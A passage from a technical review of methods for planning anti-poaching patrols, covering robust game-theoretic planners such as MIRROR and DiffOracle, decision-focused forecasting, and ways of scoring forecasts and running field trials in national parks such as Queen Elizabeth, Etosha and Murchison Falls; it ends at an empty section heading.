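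2. Search for a new plan that does better against nature's choice. Splitting each patrol between river and road might leave 75 animals in one case and 25 in the other, for regrets of 15 and 5. Its average regret is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is less than 8, so it joins the table.
3. Search for a new truth under which the defender's current mixture has a higher regret, and add any that turns up.
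4. Solve the larger game and repeat until neither search finds an improvement.

If step 3 finds nothing here, the new solution is to patrol only the river half the time and split the patrol between the river and the road the rest of the time, for an expected regret of 7.5 in both cases. It no longer includes patrolling only the road. DiffOracle, which plans patrols against a diffusion model, builds on the same method.

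### MIRROR

Xu and colleagues applied this method to their logistic model of deterrence in MIRROR, which plans several periods ahead. In each period, a poacher sets a snare in a cell with a probability that depends on its attractiveness *z* and on the last period's patrols there and in neighbouring cells. The wildlife in the cell then changes to

max(previous wildlife^ψ − α × snare × (1 − effort), 0)

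where the snare is one set in the previous period and effort runs from 0 to 1. A full search therefore prevents all the harm. The exponent ψ is above 1 to represent natural growth, although with that formula a population below 1 would shrink even without poaching. The rangers try to have as much wildlife as possible at the end of the last period.

The planner knows only a range for each cell's attractiveness. The default range is wide, at 3 units. For example, a cell with *z* between −4.5 and −1.5 has a 1.1% to 18% chance of a snare before any patrols.

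A plan is a rule for dividing effort in each period, given the wildlife and the effort in the period before. MIRROR trains a small neural network to find such rules by trial and error in a simulator. Finding the parameters with the highest regret is harder, because regret depends on the best plan for those parameters, which is also unknown. MIRROR therefore searches for the parameters and a rival plan together. Training sometimes misses the best plan, so MIRROR also adds plans trained on slightly altered parameters. It stops after at most ten rounds.

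If both searches always found the best answer, MIRROR would get as close as the planner wanted to the lowest possible maximum regret in a finite number of rounds, but neural networks don't guarantee that they will.

Xu and colleagues compared MIRROR with four alternatives in a simulator based on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. The alternatives were a plan for the middle of every parameter range, a random plan, and two versions of a robust learning method, one designed to guard against the lowest reward and the other against the highest regret. They varied the number of periods, the size of the park, the strength of deterrence, the starting wildlife, the budget and the width of the ranges. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, and its lead grew with the number of periods. Planning took 5 to 15 hours of computing, which is acceptable for patrols that rangers plan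 monthly.

But the design of the comparison seems to favour MIRROR. The team calculated each method's maximum regret from a table of plans and parameters that MIRROR had built during its search. MIRROR chooses the mixture of plans with the lowest maximum regret in such a table, so no other method could have beaten it if the table was the same. A fairer test would draw new parameters from the ranges, find a good plan for each by some other method, and measure every method's regret against those plans.

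MIRROR also treats the strength of deterrence as known. Its default coefficient is −5, which means that full effort in a cell cuts the odds of a snare there in the next period by more than 99%. Xu and colleagues estimated far weaker effects from patrol records. The scales may differ, since their estimates are for one standard deviation of effort and the simulator's coefficient is for full effort, but full effort would have to equal about 30 standard deviations for their monthly estimate of −0.165 to match. A planner who trusted −5 would move patrols around the park to scare poachers off for a month at a time, when most of them might not react at all. Giving the deterrence coefficient a range, perhaps one that includes zero, would make more sense.

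### When the model of the adversary is wrong

MIRROR protects the park only if the true values lie within the ranges. Ideally, a planner would do nearly as well as possible when the behavioural model is right and acceptably when it is wrong. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which one player receives a prediction of the other's payoffs. It proves that, in general, no strategy can guarantee both a nearly optimal result when the prediction is accurate and, when it is wrong, a result about as good as repeating the best single action throughout.

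Their opponent is an algorithm that learns systematically from every round, unlike a poacher, but the trade-off probably applies to parks anyway. A manager who follows the model closely gives up some protection against its errors, and has to decide how much to give up.

The amount of poaching can change as well as its location, but SUQR cannot represent changes in the amount. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes change in every round, while the defender sees only the total result. The method's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds, which is slow if a round is a month. The method also requires the defender to know what attackers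 gain from each target, and attackers to respond perfectly to the patrols.

Planners may also misjudge how poachers feel about risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* examines this with a game from GUARD, a toolkit that builds security games from real data. The game uses 1,592 GPS positions of elephants, recorded in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon between 2003 and 2007. The positions are grouped into ten targets, which two patrol teams guard. Elephants move, so a poacher cannot be sure of finding any at a given target. The more risk-averse the simulated poachers were, the more they spread their attacks across targets, and the best patrol plan then concentrated on the targets where elephants were most common.

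The paper also calculated plans from the first 70% of the positions and tested them on the rest. Allowing for the poachers' attitude to risk helped most when each team could guard only one target. It made almost no difference when two teams could cover up to seven targets between them. Rangers with long, flexible routes may therefore be able to ignore this detail of the adversary model. The game has no records of poaching, so it cannot show how risk-averse real poachers are.

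### Training a forecast for the plan

All of these methods start with a model trained to be accurate. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, argue that accuracy can be the wrong goal when an opponent reacts to the plan. Their proof uses a game with nine cells. If a poacher strikes a cell with *s* elephants that rangers guard with probability *c*, the rangers' payoff is *s* × (2*c* − 1). The middle cell has three elephants, six cells have one each and two have none. The poacher knows these numbers, but the rangers have only a forecast of them.

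| Forecast | Total error, in elephants | Chance that rangers guard the middle cell | Rangers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 37% | 0.79 |
| One elephant in every cell | 4 | 11% | 2.33 |
| Nine in the middle, none elsewhere | 12 | Over 50% | At most 1 |

The forecast of one elephant everywhere is much closer to the truth, but it leads rangers to spread out evenly, and the poacher strikes the middle. The forecast of nine is badly wrong but leads rangers to guard the right cell. Average error weights mistakes in all cells equally, but a mistake about the richest cell harms the plan most.

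Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting model so that its forecasts lead to good patrol plans. For each set of training data, the program makes a forecast, calculates the best patrols for it, lets a simulated poacher respond, and adjusts the model to improve the rangers' payoff. Handina and colleagues tested this on GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia, with nine cells and 396 daily games from February 2013 to March 2014.

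| How they trained the forecast | Rangers' average payoff | Average forecast error per cell |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | −0.831 | 0.110 |
| For accuracy, keeping the version with the best plans | −0.785 | 0.118 |
| For the plan | −0.404 | 0.433 |
| Alternating between accuracy and the plan | −0.173 | 0.458 |

Alternating between the two goals cut the rangers' loss by about four-fifths, although the forecast error was four times as high. Training only for the plan gave unstable results, with a standard deviation of 0.483 across five runs. In a second game, about protecting 123 Manhattan subway stations, alternating cut the loss by only about 8%.

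A lower forecast error is weak evidence that a behavioural model will give a park better patrols. The diffusion model of poachers beat linear regression by only a few per cent in mean squared error, and an advantage that small could easily disappear or reverse once a planner used each forecast to plan patrols. A park would learn more by running each model's forecast through the same planning program and comparing the resulting patrols.

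The Etosha results do not show that a park should stop training for accuracy. The model forecasts elephants. The poacher is simulated, knows exactly where the elephants are and always makes the best response. Handina and colleagues used the same kind of poacher in training and testing, so the model was trained to do well against an opponent that may not resemble real poachers. They mention earlier work that trained a model of attackers' reactions for the quality of the resulting plan, which is closer to what a park needs.

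Training the forecast for accuracy also led to better plans than training it for the plan in some of their own simulations. When animals gathered in two separate areas of unequal size, the planner mainly needed to know which area had more animals, and the forecast trained for accuracy was better at that. A forecast trained for the plan may also show nine elephants where there are three, so rangers could not use its map to check the model against what they know of the park, or to plan anything other than the patrols it was trained for.

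## Planning patrols against the worst case of a diffusion model

A diffusion model gives a planner hundreds of possible months instead of one forecast, but a model trained on 532 examples will get some of the probabilities wrong. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* presents DiffOracle, a planning method that looks for patrols that still do fairly well when the probabilities are wrong in the most damaging way. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, in which a planner guards against every probability distribution within some distance of a best estimate.

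### The worst case near a forecast

In DiffOracle, the defender divides a budget of patrol effort among the cells. A scenario is one possible month, with a snare count for each cell. The utility of a plan in a scenario is the number of animals left.

DiffOracle measures how far the true distribution *q* is from the learned distribution *p* by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q, p) = Σ q × ln(q / p)

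where the sum runs over all scenarios. It is 0 if the two are identical, and it grows as *q* puts more weight on scenarios that are unlikely under *p*. The planner chooses a radius ρ, assumes that the true divergence is at most ρ, and looks for the mixed strategy with the highest expected utility under the worst distribution in that set. MIRROR also allows for errors, but only in the parameters of a fixed formula, whereas here the whole distribution can be wrong.

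For a given plan, the worst distribution has a simple formula. Let *u* be the plan's utility in each scenario. Nature, the imaginary opponent in the double oracle method, wants to make Σ *q* × *u* as small as possible, but pays a price α for each unit of divergence. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each *q* is zero:

u + α × (ln(q / p) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for *q* and writing γ for 1/α gives

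q = p × exp(−γu) / Z

where Z is the sum of *p* × exp(−γ*u*) over all scenarios. Nature therefore multiplies each scenario's probability by a factor that is larger when the defender does badly, and then rescales.

Suppose a forecast has three scenarios, and γ is 0.2:

| Scenario | Forecast probability | Utility | exp(−0.2 × utility) | Product | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snaring | 0.6 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.32 |
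| Moderate snaring | 0.3 | 6 | 0.301 | 0.090 | 0.36 |
| Heavy snaring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.082 | 0.32 |

The expected utility falls from 7.9 to 5.67, and the divergence is 0.24. With γ at 1, heavy snaring would have a probability of 98% and the expected utility would be 1.1. With any radius above ln 10 (about 2.3), heavy snaring is certain in the worst case, so the planner would be ignoring the forecast's probabilities altogether.

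### A fixed gamma or a fixed radius

The right γ for a given radius depends on the plan. Compare the plan above with a steadier one that leaves 7, 7 and 5 animals in the three scenarios:

| | Plan 1 (10, 6, 1) | Plan 2 (7, 7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility under the forecast | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Worst case with radius 0.24 | 5.67 | 6.28 |
| Worst case with γ = 0.2 | 5.67 | 6.72 |
| Divergence of that worst case | 0.24 | 0.01 |
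| Worst case with γ = 0.2, counting nature's price | 6.86 | 6.76 |

Nature needs a γ of about 0.81 to reach a divergence of 0.24 against plan 2. DiffOracle instead uses a γ chosen by average regret on validation data, and the published algorithm has no step that adjusts it to the current plan. With a fixed γ, the planner allows for large forecast errors when judging a risky plan and tiny ones when judging a steady plan.

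A fixed γ can be used consistently if the result includes nature's penalty, KL/γ. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* does this for its risk-averse players, and the total simplifies to −ln(Z)/γ. By that measure plan 1 is slightly better than plan 2, so the choice between the two versions can change the patrols. DiffOracle leaves out the penalty when it compares plans, so its results do not correspond exactly to either version. Either solving for γ again in every round or adding the penalty would fix this.

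### Why the usual double oracle method fails

The double oracle method builds up a finite list of moves for each side. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that it also works when each side has infinitely many moves, provided that the payoffs are continuous and the moves lie in a closed, bounded set. Under these conditions, it finds an equilibrium to any required accuracy in a finite number of rounds.

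If each of nature's moves is a single scenario, its mixed strategy assigns probabilities to a finite list of scenarios. A diffusion model generates continuous numbers, such as 3.27 snares in one cell and 0.41 in the next, so any exact combination has a probability of zero under the model. The mixed strategy puts all its weight on such combinations, which makes the divergence infinite. No mixed strategy of this kind can satisfy the constraint, however large the radius.

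DiffOracle solves this by making each of nature's moves a whole distribution that lies within the radius. A mixed strategy for nature is a random choice among these distributions, which the paper calls a "mixed strategy over mixed strategies". Suppose nature uses the original forecast half the time and the reweighted one from the first table the other half. The mixture gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. Its divergence is 0.07, less than the average of the two divergences, 0.12. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's divergence never exceeds the average of its components' divergences. Every mixture therefore stays within the radius, where nature could have chosen it directly, and the best defender strategy is the same as in the original problem.

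A run of DiffOracle goes as follows:

1. Start with the diffusion model itself as nature's only distribution and a random division of effort as the defender's only plan.
2. Draw samples from each distribution on nature's list, and use them to estimate the utility of every plan against every distribution.
3. Solve this table as a zero-sum game by linear programming, which gives a mixed strategy for each side.
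4. Find the plan that does best against nature's mixture, by adjusting the efforts a little at a time within the budget.
5. Find the distribution that is worst for the defender's mixture, by the reweighting formula.
6. Add both to the lists and return to step 2.

The team stopped after 30 rounds.

### Sampling the reweighted model

Step 2 needs samples from the reweighted distributions, but the diffusion model produces samples only from the original one. The planner could weight each of those samples by exp(−γ*u*). That works if bad months are fairly common in the forecast, as in the example, where a tenth of the samples would be months of heavy snaring. If bad months are very rare, hardly any sample will contain one. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* that the number of samples needed grows exponentially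 with the divergence. The exponential factor is about 1.3 at a divergence of 0.24 and about 22,000 at a divergence of 10.

DiffOracle adapts their alternative, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers the samples while the model is still producing them. A program runs several hundred partly denoised records side by side. At each denoising step, it does three things:

1. It copies records at random in proportion to their weights, so that records with low weights tend to drop out.
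2. It moves each record one step towards a realistic month, as usual, with an extra push towards months in which the defender does badly. The direction comes from the model's best guess at the finished record and the utility of the defender's plan for that guess.
3. It gives each record a new weight, which corrects for the push.

For example, if the best guesses for two new records have utilities of 8 and 3 and γ is 0.2, the record with a utility of 3 gets e^(0.2 × 5) ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the other.

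The correction matters because early guesses are poor. In the two-area example, they are close to five snares in each area, which never happens, so a push based on them can be in the wrong direction. In two-dimensional tests by Wu and colleagues, pushing without reweighting left a large error that more samples did not reduce. With the full method, the mean squared error halved each time the number of samples doubled.

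The method takes a lot of computing. Even if the program samples each new distribution only once, 30 rounds with 500 records and 1,000 steps need 15 million passes through the network for a single group of 20 cells. That is practical for a small network and a monthly plan. *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) describes another method, which reweights the training records and trains a new diffusion model on them. A planner using DiffOracle would have to repeat that training in each round.

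### The convergence theorem

With finitely many samples, DiffOracle stops after a finite number of rounds and reaches a 4ε-equilibrium with a probability that the planner sets in advance. In this equilibrium, neither side could gain more than 4ε by switching strategy, where ε is a tolerance that the planner also chooses. The guarantee concerns the game against nature, so it does not cover poachers whose behaviour lies outside the set.

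The theorem also requires the number of samples to grow each round, in proportion to (*i* + 1)² × *i*^(1+δ) in round *i*, where δ is any positive number. Round 30 needs over 7,000 times as many as round 1, so a run that starts with 500 would end with about 3.6 million. The team used 500 in every round. In its poaching experiments, results stopped improving after about 200 samples, which suggests that 500 was enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those runs.

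The theorem assumes that snare counts have an upper limit, which is reasonable. It also assumes that utility is a smooth, concave function of patrol effort, meaning that each extra hour in a cell helps less than the one before.

But with a concave utility, the team does not need a mixed strategy to guard against the worst case, because the average of several plans does at least as well in every scenario as a random choice among them. Suppose an effort of *x* leaves a fraction e⁻ˣ of the harm in an area, and the team has one unit of effort for two areas. If it tosses a coin and uses the whole unit in one, an average of 68% of the harm remains in each. If it always uses half a unit in each, 61% remains, wherever the snares are. The paper defends mixed strategies on the grounds that poachers exploit predictable patrols, but poachers in its model respond only to last month's effort, so they cannot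 exploit this month's plan.

The experiments, though, use the wildlife formula from the section on expressiveness, max(N₀eʳ − αe^(ψz − θx), 0), which is not fully concave. (Its α is a different constant from nature's price.) Suppose N₀eʳ is 10, α and θ are 1, ψ is 0.5 and the cell has six snares. With no patrols, the population falls to zero. Half a unit of effort still leaves zero, and a full unit leaves 2.6 animals. All the benefit comes from the second half-unit, so spreading effort thinly is useless and randomising can help, whereas with a fully concave formula the defender would have no need to randomise. But the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because the search for the best plan can stop at one that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

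### The experiments

The team tested DiffOracle on synthetic data and on records from Murchison Falls. Each synthetic park has 30 cells and only 20 links between them, so it splits into at least ten disconnected pieces and is of little use for studying poaching that spreads across a landscape. The team used 4,800 of these parks for training, 200 for validation and 100 for testing. The real data are the groups of cells from the forecasting comparison, with 31 of those groups used for testing. The defender had a budget of 1 or 5 units of effort.

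The main baseline maximised expected utility over the diffusion model's samples, without allowing for errors in the model. The team ran it from five starting points and mixed the five plans equally. Another baseline alternated between improving the defender's plan and finding the worst distribution, without the double oracle method.

Regret measured how far each plan fell short of the best plan for the true snare counts. Across the four combinations of data and budget, DiffOracle's average regret was 62.2% to 74.0% lower than that of the planner that trusted the model, and its highest regret was 59% to 79% lower. It also beat the alternating method in every setting. A version that pushed samples towards bad months without reweighting them came closest to DiffOracle, which was significantly better in five of eight comparisons.

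These gains are large, and two results on the poaching data with a budget of 5 suggest that guarding against bad months caused them. Performance got much worse as γ approached zero, where DiffOracle becomes ordinary planning. It also got worse when γ was very large, as one would expect if the worst case had drifted too far from the forecast.

Some of the gain may simply come from correcting a bias in the diffusion model. The harm in the utility function grows exponentially with the number of snares, so a few cells with many snares probably account for much of the regret. If the model underestimates the snares in these cells, giving more weight to bad months would correct the bias. Raising the forecast for the riskiest cells might do nearly as well. The team tested neither that approach nor an even spread of effort.

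The use of five starting points is also suspicious. With a concave utility and a thorough search, all five should lead to equally good plans, and a mixture of those plans should be at least as good as any one of them under the model. If the plans differed in quality, part of the regret came from poor searches rather than from trusting the forecast.

The highest regret on real data is the result for one of 31 groups. Groups from the same month may also share cells, since the team grew each group around a cell with many finds. If each month supplied 20 groups, the test set would cover only two months.

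### Robust planning and expressive forecasts

Every planner in the experiments used the same diffusion model, so the 62% to 74% measures the value of robust planning given a diffusion forecast. The experiments did not test whether that forecast is better than a simpler one from a Gaussian process or a linear model.

The reweighting formula works with any model that gives probabilities, and it can be easier to apply to a Gaussian process. If the snare count in a cell has a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*², and each snare lowers the defender's utility by *b*, the worst case is a normal distribution with the same variance and mean *m* + γ*bs*², so no sampling is necessary. The mean rises most where the forecast is most uncertain, so a robust planner would tend to send more patrols there. Xu and colleagues do the opposite and subtract a penalty for uncertain cells, because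 they count finds and a patrol there may find nothing. DiffOracle counts surviving animals, and an uncertain cell may hold enough snares to kill many of them.

The two-area example shows how robustness and expressiveness can each contribute. The simple forecast treats each snare as a separate coin toss, while in truth all ten are always in the same area. These are the herd's true chances of survival:

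| Forecast | Planner trusts the forecast | Planner guards against the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate coin tosses | 0% | 33% |
| All ten in one area (the truth) | 50% | 50% |

A planner who trusts the coin-toss forecast splits the effort evenly, as before. The robust planner in the table uses a radius of 6.24, just wide enough for the set to include the truth. Its best plan is to patrol only A, patrol only B or split the effort, each with probability one third. Wherever the ten snares are, at least one of these options saves the herd. The robust planner recovers two-thirds of what the right forecast would have given. With a small radius, the planner would still split the effort every month.

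DiffOracle's experiments compare the two columns for one kind of forecast. The case for diffusion models depends on the difference between the rows, which the experiments don't test.

### Errors that the set excludes

The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that a KL set contains only distributions that give zero probability to anything the forecast rules out. If the diffusion model gives zero probability to snares in a valley that poachers have never used, the worst case does too. If the planner kept the limit of three finds per cell from the forecasting tests, DiffOracle's worst case never included a cell with four.

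Swapping the two distributions in the formula removes this restriction. Moving 20% of the probability to a scenario that the forecast rules out then gives a KL divergence of only −ln(0.8), or 0.22. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a related idea, in which the worst case can come from any diffusion model that still fits the training data well enough. On renewable-energy forecasts for places and years that differed from the training data, its method had an average squared error of 0.016, against 0.029 for a method with an ordinary KL set.

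A planner could also measure the distance between distributions by how far probability has to move. Shifting a snare line into the next cell would then count as a small change and shifting it across the park as a large one, which seems closer to how poachers behave. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) solves problems of this kind with a loop much like DiffOracle's, in which the opponent responds to each decision with a whole distribution.

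### Missed snares, later months and routes

On the real data, the snares that rangers recorded stand in for the snares that poachers set. Kong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DiffOracle, later pointed out that it ignores imperfect detection. Missed snares matter more in a planner than in a ranking of cells, because harm grows exponentially with the number of snares. Suppose ψ is 0.5 and rangers find one of five snares. The formula then puts the harm factor at 1.6 when it should be 12.2. Missed snares also distort the regret. A cell that rangers hardly visited has few recorded snares, so a plan that neglects it has low regret in the test, which favours plans that resemble past patrols.

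DiffOracle plans one month at a time. Its forecast depends on the previous month's patrols, so a plan for July does not change the poaching forecast for July. The calculation also ignores the plan's effect on August, such as heavy patrols pushing poachers into the next valley. A planner could feed each month's patrols into the next month's forecast and optimise over a season, as MIRROR does with its linear model, but small errors would add up from month to month. The team names sequential planning as future work.

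It also lets the defender divide effort among cells in any proportion, while rangers have to walk from one cell to the next. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the real choice as picking a subset of regions, and 50 regions allow over two million subsets of five. This gap is probably the easiest to close, because the double oracle method only needs a best reply from the defender, so the route program of Xu and colleagues could replace the free division of effort.

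### Separating the forecast from the planner

Researchers could test whether more expressive models improve patrols by pairing each of several forecasting models with an ordinary planner and a robust one. The models should include a linear model, a Gaussian process for counts, a mixture of adversary types and a diffusion model, all given the same terrain, weather and patrol features. The robust planner's radius should be tuned separately for each model. *Diffusion-DFL* (Zhao, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) already compares forecasting models by the quality of the decisions they lead to, though it does not study poaching. Its diffusion models, trained to improve those decisions, beat strong alternatives.

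A further forecast could test the links between cells by taking 500 samples from the diffusion model and shuffling each cell's values separately across the samples. This keeps each cell's forecast the same but removes any link between cells. If plans made from the shuffled samples do just as well, the joint distribution is not improving the plans, and a model that forecasts each cell on its own would be enough for this purpose.

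Simulated parks could provide data in which the true poaching is known. They should include several kinds of poacher, some following a linear model and some working in gangs, because a simulator with only one kind would favour whichever forecast resembles it. For real records, the researchers should use earlier months' finds to choose the groups of cells. To allow for missed snares, they should draw the "true" snares from an occupancy model fitted to the test records.

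The test would need far more than 31 groups. Suppose two forecasts lead to regrets that differ by 5% on average, and the difference varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 20%. Detecting this difference four times out of five would take about 125 test months, more than ten years of records, and poaching would change a good deal in that time. A single park's records could show a difference as large as the one between DiffOracle and ordinary planning, but a difference of a few per cent between forecasts would probably show up only in simulations or in records pooled from many parks.

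## Testing a model on held-out records and in the field

Most of the tests a forecasting model should pass need only old records and some computing time. A modeller can hold out the latest years of records, compare the model with simpler ones, check that its probabilities are accurate, and score the whole distribution it predicts. If the model does well, the park can run a blind field trial, in which rangers patrol places the model rates as high or low risk but don't know which rating each place has.

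### Later years and simple rivals

A model tested on old records should be built using only the data a park manager would have had at the time. The modeller trains on some years, uses the next year to choose settings, and scores the finished model once on the year after that. It is easy to skip the separate year for choosing settings. In her thesis, Gholami tested a hybrid model that forecasts with bagged trees and switches to a Markov random field in the parts of the park with the most finds per kilometre. She made the switch in the top 15% of areas because that gave the best score for 2014, which was also a test year. Her scores for 2015 and 2016, with a similar setting, are more reliable evidence.

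Comparisons should include logistic regression, which came close to WildFlow and beat most of the neural networks, and a map of past finds, which flags every cell where rangers found something in the training years. Gholami tested such a map at Queen Elizabeth. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Test year | Map of past finds | Support vector machine | INTERCEPT | Hybrid model |
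|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 2015 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 2016 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The map of past finds beat INTERCEPT in two of the three years. By the L&L score, which rewards a model for flagging few cells, the map won only in 2016. The comparison is rough, because INTERCEPT's figures for 2014 and 2015 match those Kar and colleagues had already published, and the test records seem to differ. About 3% of cells were positive in Kar's 2014 data and 6% in Gholami's. The hybrid clearly beat the map, so a trained model can add something. But researchers who compare a new model only with other trained models may not notice that a map of past finds does nearly as well.

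A slightly better list would include the cells around each find. *Randomized hotspot strategy is effective in countering bushmeat poaching by snaring* mapped the likelihood of snaring at a World Heritage site in Kenya from 147 km of searches, then simulated several ways of removing snares. The simulated rangers recovered the largest share of snares when they returned more often to areas next to earlier finds.

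Neither list helps in cells where rangers have never found illegal activity, so a modeller should also report the model's scores for those cells alone. If the model beats the map only in cells where rangers have already found illegal activity, the park may not need it.

### Checking calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. To check this, a modeller counts the finds in held-out rows with forecasts between, say, 15% and 25%. Suppose there are 1,000 such rows with an average forecast of 20%, and rangers found poaching in 120 of them. Chance alone would rarely move the share of rows with finds more than about 2.5 percentage points from 20%, so a share of 12% means the model overestimates the risk. The real margin is somewhat wider because snares in neighbouring cells tend to appear together.

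The modeller should repeat the check separately for lightly and heavily patrolled cells. A model can be right on average but overestimate finds on short patrols and underestimate them on long ones, which would mislead a planner deciding where an extra kilometre of patrol would be most useful.

For snare counts, the modeller can draw 100 samples for each cell and rank the real count among them, breaking ties at random. The real count should be above 90 of the samples in about a tenth of cells. If that happens in a quarter of cells, the model underestimates snare counts in bad months.

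The same check works for the total over a group of cells, where it can show that a model has missed correlation between them. In the earlier valley example, one gang sets snares in all ten cells in one month out of ten. A model that treats the cells as independent gives a 35% chance that the valley has no snares in a given month, but the true chance is 90%. A year or two of thorough searches would reveal the error.

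### Scoring the whole distribution

A score is proper if, on average, no forecast can do better than the true probabilities. The usual proper score for a yes-or-no label is log loss, −ln of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the true chance of a find is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an average log loss of 0.325 and a forecast of 20% has 0.362. Doubling every probability in the park in this way would leave AUC and AUPR unchanged but worsen the log loss. Kong and colleagues calculated log loss for each cell to find where WildFlow improved most on logistic regression, though they ranked the models by AUPR.

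Averaging log loss over cells still tests each cell separately. A joint log loss needs the probability of the exact pattern of snares across the park, which is hard to get from a diffusion model because it produces samples instead of probabilities. The energy score needs only samples:

energy score = average distance from a sample to what happened − ½ × average distance between two samples

Each sample is a list of snare counts, one per cell, and the distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when samples are far from the true counts. The second lowers it when samples differ from one another. Without the second term, a model could score well by always predicting something in the middle.

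In the two-area example, a gang sets ten snares in A or ten in B with equal probability. The table gives scores for four forecasts from the section on expressiveness. Each forecast's score is the same whichever area the gang chooses.

| Forecast | Average distance to what happened | Average distance between samples | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five snares in each area | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 |
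| Ten separate coin tosses | 7.07 | 2.49 | 5.83 |
| Ten or none in each area, areas independent | 8.54 | 8.54 | 4.27 |
| Ten in one area and none in the other (the truth) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.54 |

All four forecasts have the same AUC, AUPR and squared error. Each predicts an average of five snares in each area, so the squared error is always 25 per area. Each also rates A and B as equally risky, so the forecasts tie on any score based on ranking.

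The last two rows differ only in the link between the areas. A modeller can produce the third row from the fourth by shuffling each area's values separately across the samples, as in the proposed test of patrol plans. If shuffling a diffusion model's samples doesn't worsen its energy score on held-out months, those records provide no evidence that the links it learned are real.

With 20 or more cells, the effect of a few links can be small compared with the month-to-month noise, and one cell with 50 snares can outweigh all the others. Taking the square root of each count reduces the influence of such a cell. The modeller should decide to do this before seeing the results.

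### When missed poaching rewards the wrong model

All these scores compare a forecast with what rangers found. Suppose a park has 100 cells near its patrol posts and 100 remote cells. Poachers are active in 20 of the near cells, where rangers detect 80% of activity, and in 60 of the remote cells, where they detect 10%. The records show finds in 16 near cells and 6 remote ones.

| Forecast | AUC on the records | AUC on the real poaching |
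|---|---|---|
| Remote cells are riskier (true) | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Near cells are riskier (false) | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The false forecast scores much better than the true one on the records, and more records of the same kind would make that result more certain. The L&L score avoids treating empty cells as safe, but the false forecast still scores higher, with 1.06 against 0.15 when each forecast flags its riskier half of the park. L&L works only if the finds are a fair sample of all the poaching, and these finds come mostly from places that are easy to search.

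A proper score has the same weakness. It rewards a model for predicting the right distribution of finds, which a model can do while underestimating how much poaching there is and overestimating how much of it rangers detect. A park can avoid this problem by measuring detection separately. Staff can hide replica snares, as O'Kelly and colleagues did in Cambodia, or send several teams to search the same randomly chosen cells. Even a few dozen well-searched cells could show that remote areas are riskier than the records suggest.

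### The first trials at Queen Elizabeth

Kar and colleagues ran the first field trial of a trained poaching model, INTERCEPT, in Queen Elizabeth National Park. They picked two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where INTERCEPT predicted several attacks and rangers had seldom patrolled. Rangers got GPS points and chose for themselves where to search around them. In a month they found an elephant with its tusks cut off, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares, one active wire snare, and signs of trespassing such as litter and ashes.

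The cache and the roll of snares were valuable finds because poachers had not yet set those snares. Kar and colleagues report that rangers made ten times as many findings as the historical average. But that average is the number of crimes rangers recorded per month in and around areas they seldom visited, so any intensive month of patrols would probably have beaten it. As Xu and colleagues point out, the trial had no control group, so it was inconclusive.

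Gholami and her colleagues tested their hybrid model in the same park with a proper comparison of high-risk and low-risk areas. They divided the park into 544 possible areas of nine square kilometres, all within 5 km of a patrol post and none with unusually heavy or light patrols in the past. They called an area high-risk if the model flagged at least half of its cells. Rangers patrolled 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk areas from November 2016 to March 2017 without being told which were which.

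| | High-risk areas | Low-risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 5 | 22 |
| Kilometres walked | 129.54 | 322.33 |
| Snare sightings | 15 | 4 |
| Sightings per km | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| Areas with any sighting | 2 | 3 |

Per kilometre, rangers saw about nine times as many snares in the high-risk areas. Gholami reports twelve times as many, which is the ratio of the rounded rates, 0.12 and 0.01. Both figures depend heavily on one area, because the published mean of 3 sightings per high-risk area and standard deviation of 5.2 are possible only if rangers made 12 sightings in one area and 3 in another. Rangers found snares in two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones. If the risk labels meant nothing, a gap at least that large in favour of the high-risk areas would still appear about 22% of the time, so the result supports the model only weakly.

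The patrols continued until June 2017, and Gholami later re-sorted the same 27 areas using forecasts from iWare-E. Over eight months, areas that iWare-E rated high-risk had 20 of the 22 finds, although they made up only 28% of the total. That is a good result on held-out records, but it is not a blind trial of iWare-E because she calculated it after the patrols. Her significance tests also need care, as one gives the hybrid model a p-value of 0.0003 for a quarter in which rangers had only one find. If they patrolled the areas evenly, a single find would land in one of the five high-risk areas by chance almost one time in five.

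### Murchison Falls and Srepok

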